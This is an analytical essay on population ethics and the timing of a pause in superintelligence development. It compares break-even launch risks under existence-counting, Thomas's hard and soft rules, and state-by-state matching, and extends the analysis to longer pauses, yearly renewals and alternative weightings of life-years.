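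Thomas takes this problem seriously. In one of his cases, like the earlier coin toss with Ben and Dot, we choose between creating Eve at level 1 if a coin lands heads and creating her at level 10 if it lands tails. If we knew how the coin would land, either choice would be permissible. So why should not knowing require us to choose level 10? Thomas calls it quite unclear what to say. His principles require only that we treat the case like an ordinary non-identity case, so we must choose level 10 on a wide view but not on a narrow one.

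One of his arguments for this parallel begins with the non-identity case. We can create a child at level 1 or a different child at level 10, and on any wide view we must create the child at level 10. Suppose we call the two possible children Ann and Bea, but don't know which name belongs to which child. If Ann is the first child, she exists only under the first option, at level 1. If she is the second child, she exists only under the second option, at level 10. Ann and Bea then each have the same prospects as Eve in the coin case, with our uncertainty about names in place of the coin.

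We have changed only how we refer to the children, so it is hard to see how the right choice could change. If it doesn't change, and if what we ought to do depends on each person's prospects, we must choose level 10 in the coin case too. One could resist this conclusion by saying that only some ways of naming people are legitimate. Thomas doubts that there is an easy way to pick out the legitimate ones, and cites work by the philosopher Anna Mahtani.

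Matching state by state also has trouble with small chances of a bad life. In another of Thomas's cases, Eve will have a life at level 100 if a coin lands heads or tails, but at level −1 if it lands on its edge. If we apply the riskless rule in each state, we ignore her good life on heads and on tails because it is surplus, but count her bad life on the edge, so the rule would require us not to create her. Since almost any child might have a bad life, this seems to rule out having children at all. Averaging over the states first avoids the problem, because Eve's expected welfare is very high.

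The same thing could happen with a pause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the world becomes so grim during the pause that the children have bad lives on average. In states where an early launch would have failed, we would count that misery against waiting but ignore the cases where the same generation is happy. People drawn to state-by-state matching because it seems neutral about these children should not want that result.

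Of the two approaches, Thomas's is better supported by argument as a general way to handle risk. Its weakness is what it implies about the cohort when launch risks are high, but we can fix that without matching state by state.

### Letting new lives justify waiting

A soft version of the rule fixes this problem. Under it, the 390 million surplus lives still can't require us to wait, but they can cancel reasons to launch now. If they are good enough to cancel those reasons completely, we may either launch now or wait.

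With a 30% risk today, the hard rule favours launching now by 87 billion life-years (129 billion from the matched children minus 42 billion from the living). The surplus lives contain 491 billion life-years, far more than is needed to offset this, so either option is permissible.

The soft rule gives a range of risks instead of a single break-even point. Below 25.8%, waiting isn't justified even if we count the surplus lives, so we must launch now. Above 31.1%, we must wait. Between these figures, we may do either. The lower figure is the break-even risk on the existence-counting view and the upper figure is the break-even risk on the hard rule, because adding the surplus lives to the hard rule's sum gives the existence-counting total.

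New lives could also cancel less than their full value. Thomas mentions counting them at half value in a narrow version of the soft view. Here, that would shrink the range to 28.2–31.1%.

The soft rule avoids the odd result at a 99% risk. If we consider only the cohort, the surplus lives would easily justify waiting. The rule also gives the answer that Roberts and Thomas find plausible in Eve's case, which is that we may choose either the certain life at level 9 or the chance of a life at level 10.

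Thomas's working paper leaves open the choice between hard and soft views. According to its abstract, the published version gives new arguments that creating good lives can justify doing harm but not require it. The working paper also suggests that an option might be better in terms of expected total welfare even if we aren't required to choose it. If so, waiting would be better anywhere between 25.8% and 31.1%, but launching now would not be wrong.

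The difference between hard and soft views would matter more if the living had less at stake. Thomas imagines that present people can make a sacrifice to replace a small chance of human extinction with a great future. If the only alternative is the status quo, the hard view forbids the sacrifice and the soft view permits it. A failed launch of superintelligence would kill the living too, so they have their own reason to wait, and the two views give different verdicts only within a range of risk a few percentage points wide.

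### Which philosophers get which answer

If we add up benefits, Parfit's principle gives 25.8%. Hare and Frick both seem to regard prevented good lives as no loss, but neither gives a rule for risk that settles which figure follows. Their views could fit either comparing averages, which gives 31.1%, or matching state by state, which gives 29.4%.

The verdict of Meacham's view is the hardest to determine, because it depends on how we measure harm. If we measure it within each state, nobody in the cohort suffers more than a five-year shortfall, and the answer is again 29.4%. However, Thomas reads a brief remark by Meacham as proposing that we measure harm by each person's expected welfare. If non-existence counts as zero in that expectation, launching now gives a child of the cohort 980 expected years instead of 1,259, which looks like a serious harm. Meacham's view would then favour caution,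 for much the same reason as Parfit's. Thomas warns, though, that counting non-existence as zero risks turning the view into one that simply maximises total welfare.

### Using real death rates

The UN's projections imply that 8% of people alive today would die during the pause, rather than 22%. At 8%, waiting gives the living about 9.6 years before the launch and 1,288 × (1 − 0.349p) years after it, and the break-even risk for the living alone falls from 29.5% to 10.8%.

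This is a much larger change than any the cohort makes. At a launch risk of 20%, replacing the 2.5% death rate with the real one changes the verdict of every rule from launching now to waiting. Waiting then gives the living an average of 1,208 years, compared with 1,120 if we launch now. Anyone deciding whether a ten-year pause is worthwhile should therefore check the mortality figures before worrying about prevented births.

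The cohort's effects shrink as well. The break-even risk becomes 9.3% on the existence-counting view, 11.5% on Thomas's hard rule and 10.7% when we match state by state.

We should also drop the assumption that no child dies during the pause, since about 4% of the cohort would die before a launch at the end of 2036. If a successful launch today would have given those children 1,400 years, the cohort loses an average of 56 years per child by waiting. That is generous to the case for speed, because it assumes that new treatments would reach every child at once. With this figure, the break-even risks rise to 10.1% on the existence-counting view, 12.4% on the hard rule and 11.5% when we match state by state. Matching state by state now favours speed slightly, because children die during the pause even in states where both launches would succeed.

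Child deaths also affect how much a prevented life has to matter before the cohort favours caution. Suppose we use Thomas's comparison but count the surplus lives at some fraction of their value instead of ignoring them. The cohort then favours caution if the fraction is more than about 26% with the original figures, or more than about 65% with real death rates for adults and children. For someone who thinks a prevented life is a real but minor loss, the cohort might therefore favour speed.

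| Rule | Effect of the cohort | Break-even risk, original figures | Break-even risk, real death rates for adults and children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people only | Not counted | 29.5% | 10.8% |
| Existence-counting | Towards caution, by 3.7 points (0.7 with real rates) | 25.8% | 10.1% |
| Thomas, wide and hard | Towards speed, by 1.6 points in both cases | 31.1% | 12.4% |
| State by state, any launch safe today also safe later | Almost none; under 1 point towards speed with real rates | 29.4% | 11.5% |
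| Thomas, wide and soft | Either option permissible within a range | 25.8% to 31.1% | 10.1% to 12.4% |

With the original figures, counting the cohort changes the verdict only if today's launch risk is between about 26% and 31%. On existence-counting views, the verdict changes from launching to waiting if the risk is between 25.8% and 29.5%. On the hard rule, it changes from waiting to launching if the risk is between 29.5% and 31.1%. With real death rates, the corresponding ranges are 10.1% to 10.8% and 10.8% to 12.4%. With either set of death rates, every rule in the table favors launching now if today's risk is 5% and waiting ten years if it is 50%.

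## Changing the length of the pause and the generations counted

The pauses that people have actually proposed range from two weeks to for ever, and ten years is only a convenient figure between them.

### Waits of a few months

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but wants laws to slow it down. Among other measures, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which companies could not use a much more capable new model to improve later models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

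About 365,000 children are born every day, so 22 million would be born in 60 days and 33 million in 90. The launch might be delayed by more than one waiting period, since companies would have to wait again with each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates come from models built by the same forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Amodei had hoped for a longer delay, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026, quoted by Gould and Bostock) that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

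If a five-month pause started today, a wide view would add nobody to the sum. All the children born during the pause have already been conceived, and we count them with the living.

| Delay | Births during it | Not yet conceived when it starts |
|---|---|---|
| 37 days (a 14-day wait) | 13 million | None |
| 126 days (a 60-day wait) | 46 million | None |
| 6 months | 67 million | None |
| 2 years | 266 million | 170 million |
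| 10 years | 1.34 billion | 1.24 billion |
| 30 years | About 4 billion | About 3.9 billion |

The six months and two years in the table come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It estimates that the United States could gain around six months by pausing alone, before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese agreement without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

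The result is less clear-cut if we decide on a waiting period now but superintelligence is still two years off. The children born in the extra 126 days have not yet been conceived, so a wide view includes them. There would be only one of them for every 180 people now alive, but they could still matter to the result because a delay of 126 days makes little difference to anyone else either.

With real death rates and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, people alive today gain from a 126-day pause if the risk at the original launch date is above 6.1%. On an existence-counting view, adding the 46 million children born during the pause changes this threshold by less than 0.05 percentage points. On Thomas's hard rule, the threshold rises to 7.0%, because each of these children has to live through the launch and we compare them with children born after a success. This ignores deaths among newborns,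 which a launch could hardly prevent within weeks. So for delays of a few months, including these children matters only on the hard rule, and only if we think the launch risk is very close to 6 or 7%.

### Pauses with no end date

The July 2026 letter from AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is harder to assess because it specifies no length. The signatories want the world to have "the option to buy time", but the letter does not commit them to using it. If governments used the option, the number of children affected would depend on the length of the delay.

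Yudkowsky and Soares want a much longer pause. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have countries agree not to build superintelligence or permit work that materially advances towards it. *Article XV* gives the treaty unlimited duration. A country could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but this would not be a way to end the pause, because the country would have to spend those months helping inspectors certify that it would be unable to build superintelligence afterwards.

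A pause of unlimited duration could still end. Bostrom reads Yudkowsky and Soares as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, perhaps with the help of genetically enhanced researchers. Those researchers would presumably have to be born and grow up first, so a thirty-year delay would be fairly short. *An International Agreement* likewise proposes a halt until superintelligence can be built safely, which could take decades. About 4 billion children would be born in thirty years, and the oldest would have children of their own by the end.

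### When a group stops gaining from delay

With a pause this long, we need to know whether the children born early in it would want it to continue. The condition for waiting another year, which we used earlier for the population as a whole, works for any group if we put in that group's own yearly death rate, m. If safety work lowers the launch risk at rate r, the group stops gaining from delay once the risk has fallen to

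P = (m − m1)/(m + r),

where m1 is, as before, the yearly death rate after a successful launch.

| Group | Yearly death rate | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with about ten years left | 10% | 90% | 48% | 13% |
| Average person in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 69% | 19% | 3.4% |
| Newborns, at a constant 1 in 73 | 1.4% | 55% | 11% | 1.8% |
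| Children under five, at the real rate | 0.75% | 39% | 6% | 1% |
| Older children, if their rate is 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.04% |

The rate of 1 in 73 comes from assuming that a newborn with a life expectancy of 73 years is equally likely to die at any age. But children mostly die either very young or in old age. If 3.7% of children die before the age of five, their yearly rate over that period averages 0.75%, which happens to match the rate for everyone now alive. After that it drops close to the 0.07% that Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch. A child whose death rate is already that low has nothing to gain from hurrying the launch, and the formula gives a stopping risk of zero.

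This makes a large difference to whether a ten-year pause should be extended to twenty years. Suppose the launch risk is 20% today, and so 7.0% in ten years and 2.4% in twenty. The table compares the two launch dates as judged in year ten. The real-rate rows assume that 1% of the children, and 9% of the people alive today who survive to year ten, die in the second decade.

| Alive at year ten | Years ahead, launch at year 10 | Years ahead, launch at year 20 | Later launch is better if today's risk is above |
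|---|---|---|---|
| Children of the pause, constant 1 in 73 | 1,302 | 1,200 | 50% |
| Children of the pause, real rates | 1,302 | 1,362 | 1.3% |
| People alive today, real rates | 1,302 | 1,253 | 35% |

With the constant rate, the children would lose about a century each from the second decade of waiting. With real rates, they would gain 60 years each. The older generation would lose 50 years each, but it is six times as large, so the children's gain offsets about a fifth of its loss and the total still favours launching at year ten.

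The children born in the first decade count on every view. If the two policies are identical until year ten, the same children will have been born by then under both, so even a necessitarian comparing the two launch dates today has to count them. The people whose existence depends on the choice are those born in the second decade.

### What a permanent ban would cost

Delay is better for the children only up to a point. At year ten they would have an average of about 71 years left without a launch, or 1,302 if we launched then at a risk of 7%. Under a permanent ban they would therefore lose an average of more than 1,200 years each. A ban would be better for them than a launch at year ten only if the launch risk were still above about 95% after ten years of safety work.

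Even a very high risk today can't justify a permanent ban on superintelligence unless safety work makes almost no progress. Someone who puts the risk today at 99% and expects it to fall by 10% a year should expect it to be 35% at year ten, which is far too low to justify banning superintelligence for good.

The case for a ban is easier to make if success would bring much less. If success added only 20 years to each child's life, a ban would be better than a launch at year ten whenever the risk by then was above 22%, which corresponds to a risk of 63% today. With a 20% risk today, each child would lose about 14 years under the ban.

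Few people ask for a permanent ban, but a temporary one might become permanent. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong, and thinks the danger depends on who imposes the pause. When the leading company pauses alone, the pause ends as competitors catch up. A strictly enforced global prohibition has no such limit, because development would have stopped everywhere.

With real death rates and a 20% launch risk today, people alive today would get an average of 1,208 more years of life if we wait ten years, 1,120 if we launch now, and 45 if the pause never ends. An 8% chance that the pause never ends would therefore cancel their expected gain from waiting. For the children born during the pause, on an existence-counting view, the figure is 11%. These chances are low enough that how a pause ends may matter as much as how long it lasts.

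### Adding a second decade of births

So far the sum has left out everyone born after the pause. Extending the original example (launching now or in ten years, with a death rate of 2.5%) by another decade adds another 1.3 billion children, born in years ten to twenty. Both possible launch dates come before their births, so under either policy they live 1,400 years if the launch succeeds and are never born if it fails.

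On an existence-counting view, these children can expect 1,400 × (1 − p) years if we launch now and 1,400 × (1 − 0.349p) if we wait, so waiting is better by 912p years each. That is nearly the same as for the first cohort. At a risk of 25%, the figures in billions of life-years are:

| | In favour of waiting |
|---|---|
| People alive today | −376 |
| Born in the first decade | +303 |
| Born in the second decade | +296 |

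If we stop counting after ten years, the total is −73 and we should launch now, but counting another ten years raises it to +223, which means we should wait.

Thomas's hard rule gives the second decade almost no weight. Waiting makes these children more likely to exist but doesn't change the average life of those who do, and extra good lives don't count under the rule. If we match children by year of birth, the second decade adds nothing.

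The rule as Thomas states it pools all the contingent people, so some of the children born in the second decade after an early launch are matched with children who had to live through the later launch. At a 30% risk, this slightly increases future people's part of the case against waiting, from 129 billion life-years to 136 billion. It never exceeds 144 billion, however many generations we add.

The next table shows the break-even risks for longer horizons if births after 2100 continue at today's rate. In each cell, the first figure uses the original death rate and the second uses real death rates.

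| Births counted | Existence-counting | Thomas, wide and hard |
|---|---|---|
| First ten years (1.3 billion) | 25.8%; 10.1% | 31.1%; 12.4% |
| First twenty years (2.6 billion) | 22.9%; 8.9% | 31.2%; 12.4% |
| Until 2100 (about 9 billion) | 14.6%; 5.6% | 31.2%; 12.4% |
| A thousand years (130 billion) | 1.9%; 0.7% | 31.3%; 12.4% |

A soft view permits either option when the risk is between the two break-even figures, and counting more births widens that range. If we count births until 2100 and keep the original death rate, the range is 14.6–31.2%. If we count a thousand years of births, a soft view permits a ten-year pause at almost any launch risk, but still doesn't require one when the risk is below 31.3%.

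### Astronomical waste

A thousand years is short compared with how long humanity might last. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) supposes that our descendants could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours and contains roughly ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

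Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any delay we could cause would waste only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction would waste all of it. He estimates that, for a utilitarian maximising total welfare, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

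By that standard, even Amodei's waiting period would be worthwhile. If the launch risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, a delay of 126 days lowers it by about 0.7 percentage points. The result depends on the children born over the following centuries and hardly at all on the 46 million born during the wait.

Bostrom reached a different verdict for people with person-affecting views. He argued that they should care about speed as well as safety, because they have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive will die of old age before the new technology arrives. But the view he had in mind was narrow. In a footnote, he observed that our actions will mostly change which people exist in future, and held that on a person-affecting view this gives us no general moral reason to act one way or another. Defenders of wide views reject the second claim. If they also think a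 prevented good life is a loss, their position is much closer to that of Bostrom's utilitarian than to the person-affecting view he described.

The argument doesn't support a permanent ban. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, and never building the technology needed to settle other stars would presumably do that.

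It doesn't support an extremely long pause either, if safety work goes well. When future generations dominate the sum, the main danger in waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. We can reuse the stopping formula with the yearly chance of that in place of m, and zero in place of m1 if a safe superintelligence would remove the danger. At 0.08% a year, the earlier figure for extinction risks other than AI, we should launch once the risk from AI falls to about 0.75%. If that risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this takes 31 years. Roughly a quarter of the people now alive would be dead by then. Bostrom's 2026 paper cites a simple model by Binder that weighs the same two risks.

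### Whether we can stop at ten years

On an existence-counting view, stopping the count at ten years is hard to defend. A child who would have been born in January 2037 loses as much by never existing as one who would have been born in December 2036. The end of the pause is a natural cutoff for counting who would live through the launch, but on this view a prevented birth is a loss whether or not the child would have lived through it.

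It is reasonable to give later births less weight because they are less certain to happen, but that weight should decline gradually instead of dropping to zero after ten years. If we assume a 0.08% chance each year that humanity dies out for some other reason, the births after year ten still add up to about 160 billion. If we count prevented lives at half weight, as a Two-Tier View might, it takes twice as many generations to reach the same total, but the total still dominates if we count enough of them.

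A better way to resist is to deny that the larger total determines what we ought to do. Parfit's ranking of outcomes could place waiting far higher, but anyone who remains neutral about creating people already accepts that we sometimes don't have to bring about the better outcome. They can count all the generations and still hold that we have no duty to sacrifice the living for future people. This position is close to a soft view, and it gives up the claim that we must wait for the sake of future generations.

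On an existence-neutral view, stopping the count at ten years is a sound approximation if life after a successful launch would be equally good under both policies. This is because only the children born during the pause have to live through a launch that would otherwise have happened before they were born.

The approximation fails, though, if one policy leads to permanently worse lives. Suppose a ten-year pause has a 1% chance of becoming a permanent ban. Under the ban, later generations would still exist but live for about 74 years instead of 1,400. An existence-neutral view counts that loss, because the same places are filled under both policies, but with worse lives under one. With a 20% launch risk and real death rates, Thomas's hard rule favours waiting if we count one decade of births, but the 1% chance makes it favour launching now if we count about three hundred years of births. A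 pause that made everybody's life after the launch slightly better would have the reverse effect, and could outweigh every consideration in favour of speed.

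## Deciding whether to renew a pause each year

So far we have assumed that someone picks a launch date today and everyone keeps to it. Governments would more likely review a pause every year or so. At each review the launch risk would be lower than before, new children would be alive, and different people might be in charge. Wide views have particular difficulty with choices made in steps, and Thornley uses this difficulty to argue against all wide views.

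### Two levers

Thornley imagines two levers that control whether Amy and Bobby exist. Pulling the left lever creates Amy, whose life would be barely good (level 1). Leaving the right lever up creates Bobby, whose life would be at level 100, and pulling it means he never exists.

| | Leave the right lever up | Pull the right lever |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the left lever up | Bobby at 100 | Nobody |
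| Pull the left lever | Amy at 1 and Bobby at 100 | Amy at 1 |

In One-Shot Non-Identity, a rope ties the levers together, so we can only pull both or neither. This is the familiar choice between Amy and Bobby, and on any wide view it is wrong to pull both. In Two-Shot Non-Identity, there is no rope, and we make an irreversible decision about the left lever before deciding about the right one.

Thornley makes three assumptions about the two cases:

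1. If it is wrong to pull both levers with the rope, it is also wrong without it.
2. Without the rope, it isn't wrong to pull the left lever. Doing so gives Amy a good life and leaves us free to create Bobby too.
3. Whether it is wrong to pull the right lever doesn't depend on what we did with the left one.

The first two assumptions imply that anyone who has pulled the left lever must not pull the right one. The third extends this to people who did not pull the left lever. But for them, not pulling the right lever means creating Bobby when they could have created nobody. So they would have a duty to create a happy person, and person-affecting views deny any such duty. Anyone who holds a wide view must therefore reject at least one of the assumptions.

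### Three ways out

If we reject the first assumption and hold that the rope matters, then we may do in two movements what we may not do in one, even though the number of movements makes no difference to Amy or Bobby. The philosopher Olle Risberg suggested in defence that removing the rope also adds two options, creating both people and creating neither, and that these might make it permissible to create only Amy. Thornley objects that adding options shouldn't make a wrong choice permissible, a principle that comes from the economist Amartya Sen. Letting us create only Amy also goes against the spirit of a wide view, since we could still create only Bobby.

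Many real parents also face two separate levers. Parfit's fourteen-year-old girl could have a child now and another at twenty-one. If it matters whether a rope ties the levers together, she does nothing wrong by having only the first child, which is the sort of verdict wide views were supposed to avoid.

A better defence is that our options shrink as we go along. Before we touch either lever, we can still create only Bobby, so it is wrong to plan on creating only Amy. Once Amy exists, we can only choose whether to create Bobby as well, and neutrality permits either choice. The drawback is that someone can pull the left lever without considering the right one, later decline to create Bobby, and perhaps do nothing wrong at any point.

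If we reject the second assumption instead, it is already wrong to pull the left lever, because we might end up creating only Amy. Thornley finds this hard to believe, especially if Amy's life would be at level 99. We also could not create both people without acting wrongly, and parents would have to put off having children for as long as they could expect to have happier ones later.

Most philosophers deny that intentions alone can make an act wrong, and those who disagree have malicious or selfish intentions in mind. This counts against the suggestion that creating Amy is wrong only if we intend not to create Bobby. That suggestion also implies that someone who had this intention, but changed their mind and created Bobby after all, would still have acted wrongly. A more promising suggestion is that pulling the left lever is wrong if it makes us sufficiently less likely to create Bobby.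 Thornley replies that in some cases it won't, and then the original problem returns.

Rejecting the third assumption means that we must create Bobby if we have already created Amy, but not otherwise. Thornley notes that this concedes a duty to create a happy person, and imagines a friend who asks for advice about having a child. Our advice would depend on the friend's past choices. If the friend already has a child whose life is worse than the new child's would be, they must have the new child. If they once declined to have a child with an even better life, they must not have this one, however wonderful its life would be.

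It is also unclear for whose sake we would have to create Bobby. It can't be for Amy's, because nothing we do with the right lever affects her. Hare's and Frick's explanations of why Clare should wait don't help either, because they concern a choice between two children, and we are no longer making that choice.

One could reply that past choices, such as promises, often affect what we must do. But a promise gives somebody a claim against us, whereas creating Amy doesn't give anybody a claim that Bobby should exist. The defence based on shrinking options seems to be the least problematic of these replies.

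### From levers to a pause

A ten-year treaty with no exit is like the levers with the rope, because one decision settles whether the children born up to 2036 arrive before or after the launch. A pause that lapses unless governments renew it each year is like the levers without the rope, because it takes ten renewals to reach the same ten years. If both routes would lead to the same births and the same launch, it is hard to see how the treaty could be wrong and the ten renewals permissible, or the other way round.

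But unlike the levers, a pause doesn't offer a choice between two single children with the option of having both. People go on having children under either policy unless a launch kills everyone. If we pause, the children who would have been born in 2028 after an early launch will never exist, and no later vote can add them. So a vote on renewal never raises the question of whether we must create an extra happy person because of something we did earlier, which is the question that causes trouble for wide views.

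Another difference is that we can no longer affect Amy's life by the time we reach the right lever, whereas the children of a pause still have nearly everything at stake at each renewal, so we would clearly be waiting for their sake. Thornley's argument may be a serious objection to wide views in general, but it doesn't show that they have contradictory implications for a pause.

### How the children's interests reverse at birth

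An existence-neutral view also has an odd implication that doesn't appear in the lever example. Children can count against a pause before they are born and in favour of extending it afterwards.

Suppose we face two decisions, one today and one at the end of 2036. Each time, we can launch at once or wait ten more years. The launch risk falls from 20% today to 7.0% in 2036 and 2.4% in 2046, and people die at real rates. The table applies Thomas's hard rule and matches children by year of birth. Its figures show the advantage of waiting, in billions of life-years.

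| | Decision today | Decision at the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | +720 | −376 |
| Children born in the first decade | −151 | +75 |
| Children born in the second decade | 0 | −101 |
| Total | +569 | −402 |

The children who would be born in the first decade of a pause don't exist today, and the rule compares them with the children who would be born after a successful early launch. On average they would live 145 years less, so their shorter lives count against waiting.

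By the end of 2036, about 1.25 billion of the children born in the first decade of the pause are alive. They can no longer be born after the launch instead, and waiting another ten years would give each of them the 60 extra years we found earlier. Since they now exist whatever we choose, this gain counts on every view, including necessitarian views. The children of the second decade now count against delay, as those of the first decade did.

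On an existence-counting view, the interests of the children born in the first decade favour waiting at both dates, by 176 billion life-years today and 75 billion in 2036.

The hard rule is consistent here because the two decisions are different. Today we are deciding whether these children will be born before or after the launch. In 2036 they will already have been born, and we will be deciding when they face it. The result is still uncomfortable. If today's risk were 12%, these children would tip the hard rule against starting a ten-year pause, but if we paused anyway, they would later count in favour of extending it.

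Yearly renewals produce the same reversal in smaller steps. This calculation leaves out child deaths and the few years of life before a launch, and assumes that a failed launch also kills unborn babies. If the risk is 20% today, a child conceived in the first year of waiting would face an 18% risk at the end of that year, an expected loss of 252 years. The rule counts this loss only for the 80% of places that a launch now could be expected to fill, so the child adds 202 years to the case against the first year of waiting. The next nine renewals cut the risk to 7.0%, and the child adds a total of 154 years to the case for them.

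The yearly decisions add up to an average of 74 years against waiting per child conceived in the ten years, compared with 78 for a single ten-year decision. So on the hard rule, the children's weight is nearly the same whether governments decide once or ten times. The gap grows with the launch risk, reaching about 60 years per child at 80%, but at that risk people already alive favour waiting so strongly that the children couldn't change the verdict.

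### Could the renewals go on for ever?

It might seem that a pause we reconsider every year would never end. If the best plan today is to wait nine years, perhaps next year's best plan will be to wait nine years from then.

Bostrom's basic model recommends a launch once the risk has fallen to a set level, so this doesn't happen. If the best wait today is 9.4 years, a year from now it will be 8.4.

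Births have little effect on when the pause ends. With a 20% risk today and actual death rates, officials who gave equal weight to everyone alive at each decision would renew the pause about eleven times and then launch. If they followed Thomas's hard rule, they would launch about a year earlier because of the children due to be conceived in the coming year.

Bostrom describes two ways a pause could go on much longer. The first is hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to care far more about what is about to happen than about what will happen later. His example is a person who resolves to go swimming but balks at getting into the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be something like 50% a minute to explain this. Leaders might likewise approve of a launch in ten years, think "not today" when the day came, and do the same with every new date.

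The second doesn't require anyone to be inconsistent. If the people with influence over the launch are always drawn from a group that is neither very old nor very sick, they may have good reason, for their own sakes, to wait for decades. Bostrom points out that by then a new cohort may have replaced them, "with its own reasons for delay". Because the group constantly replaces its older members, it might not want the launch for a long time, whereas a fixed group would grow old and eventually want it.

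We can estimate how long the renewals would continue by using the stopping formula from the discussion of longer pauses. If the people in charge always have a death rate of 0.1% a year, which is typical of young adults, they stop gaining from delay when the risk is down to 0.27%. The risk takes 41 years to fall that far from 20%. Political leaders are usually older, and with a death rate of 0.5% a year they would stop at 3.9%, after about 16 years.

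These figures assume that the people in charge think only of themselves. Bostrom notes that young people also care about their parents and grandparents, which would make young leaders less patient. He expects competition between developers to prevent endless delay in most cases, but is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

### Planning for later decisions

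Thornley compares the three ways out of the lever argument to three ways of choosing over time described by the philosopher Edward McClennen. Myopic choosers do whatever looks best at each moment. Sophisticated choosers predict their own later choices and take those as given. Resolute choosers can stick to an earlier plan, even if it means turning down something they would otherwise have chosen.

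The difference matters for a pause if the people who decide when to end it won't give everyone equal weight. The next table shows what several arrangements would mean for people alive today. The launch risk again starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

| Arrangement | Launch | Average years ahead for people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | Now | 1,120 |
| Pause with a binding end date | In 10 years | 1,208 |
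| Renewable pause, leaders' death rate always 0.5% | In about 16 years | About 1,190 |
| Renewable pause, leaders' death rate always 0.1% | In about 41 years | About 870 |

The last figure assumes that about 40% of the people alive today would have died by then, which is roughly what the UN's projections imply.

Suppose the future leaders will be the very patient ones. If people today choose myopically, they start a ten-year pause because it is better than launching now. Their successors then extend it to 41 years, which is much worse for people today than no pause. If people today are sophisticated, they foresee this and launch now. If they can bind their successors to launch in ten years, they get the best result in the table.

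Foreseeing later renewal decisions doesn't always count against starting a pause. If future leaders will have a death rate of 0.5%, a renewable pause is almost as good for people alive today as a binding one, and much better than launching now. The case for starting depends on who will be in charge, which we are not very good at predicting decades ahead.

Binding also has a downside for the children born during the pause. At the end of 2036, they would have an average of 1,302 years ahead of them if the launch went ahead, compared with about 1,370 if it happened 41 years later. But each survivor from today's population would lose about 370 years from the same delay, and these survivors would outnumber the children six to one. On any view that gives each of these people equal weight, the launch should go ahead.

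A more serious worry about a binding date is that the figures may be wrong. If safety work has stalled or tests keep failing, nobody should want to launch just because that was the date set by treaty. It makes more sense to bind ourselves to a condition, which with these figures would be to launch once the risk falls to about 6%.

Setting safety standards for a launch is harder than naming a date. Bostrom thinks that permitting a launch only when a system meets such standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but that sensible criteria could be difficult to write precisely enough. He adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. Leaders who wanted to delay could always ask for another test.

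A short fixed pause is easier to agree on and to check than a longer one. Bostrom suggests that, if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries might suspend large training runs for a set period while inspectors verified that their biggest AI centres were idle. For a longer pause, it matters what happens if governments are too divided or distracted to decide whether to continue. A pause that lapses without a new vote would end, while a treaty of unlimited duration, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose, would keep the pause going.

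## Testing the result against other weightings and criticisms

The calculations so far give every year of life equal value, no matter who lives it, when it comes or how many years the person has already lived. Few people value life exactly this way. Most changes to these assumptions alter only the size of the cohort's effect, but a few reverse its direction.

### Changing the value of the years

Each row of the table repeats the ten-year comparison with one assumption changed, except the last row, which changes two. The figures are break-even risks, so lower ones favour waiting. In each cell, the first figure uses the original death rate and the second uses real death rates for adults and children.

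| Change | Living people only | Existence-counting | Thomas, wide and hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5%; 10.8% | 25.8%; 10.1% | 31.1%; 12.4% |
| Success adds only 20 years | 10.1%; 3.5% | 8.2%; 3.1% | 11.2%; 4.1% |
| 3% yearly discount | 23.4%; 8.3% | 20.8%; 7.9% | 24.3%; 9.3% |
| Extra years worth less and less | 22.9%; 8.0% | 19.9%; 7.5% | 24.2%; 9.3% |
| Life twice as good after success | 29.9%; 11.3% | 26.2%; 10.5% | 31.5%; 12.9% |
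| Twice as good, with 3% discount | 38.2%; 25.0% | 35.1%; 23.9% | 40.1%; 27.4% |

If success adds only 20 years, then on Bostrom's figures people alive today can expect 60 × (1 − p) more years from launching now and 55.6 − 16.3p from waiting, which are equal when p is 10.1%. A child would live to 94 after a success under either policy. On an existence-counting view, launching now gives each child 94 × (1 − p) years and waiting gives 94 − 31p, so waiting is better by 63p years. Including the children lowers the break-even risk by about a fifth, compared with an eighth when success brings 1,400 years. The children have a larger effect here because the ordinary years they would lose in a catastrophe are a larger share of the total at stake.

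A 3% discount rate means caring 3% less about a year of life for each year we wait for it. Bostrom adds the rate to both death rates in his formula, which shrinks the 1,400 years after a success to the equivalent of 33. For the children, the table starts discounting today. But impatience about one's own future seems a poor reason to care less about a child because she is born in 2035. Starting at each child's birth instead only lowers the existence-counting figure from 20.8% to 20.5%.

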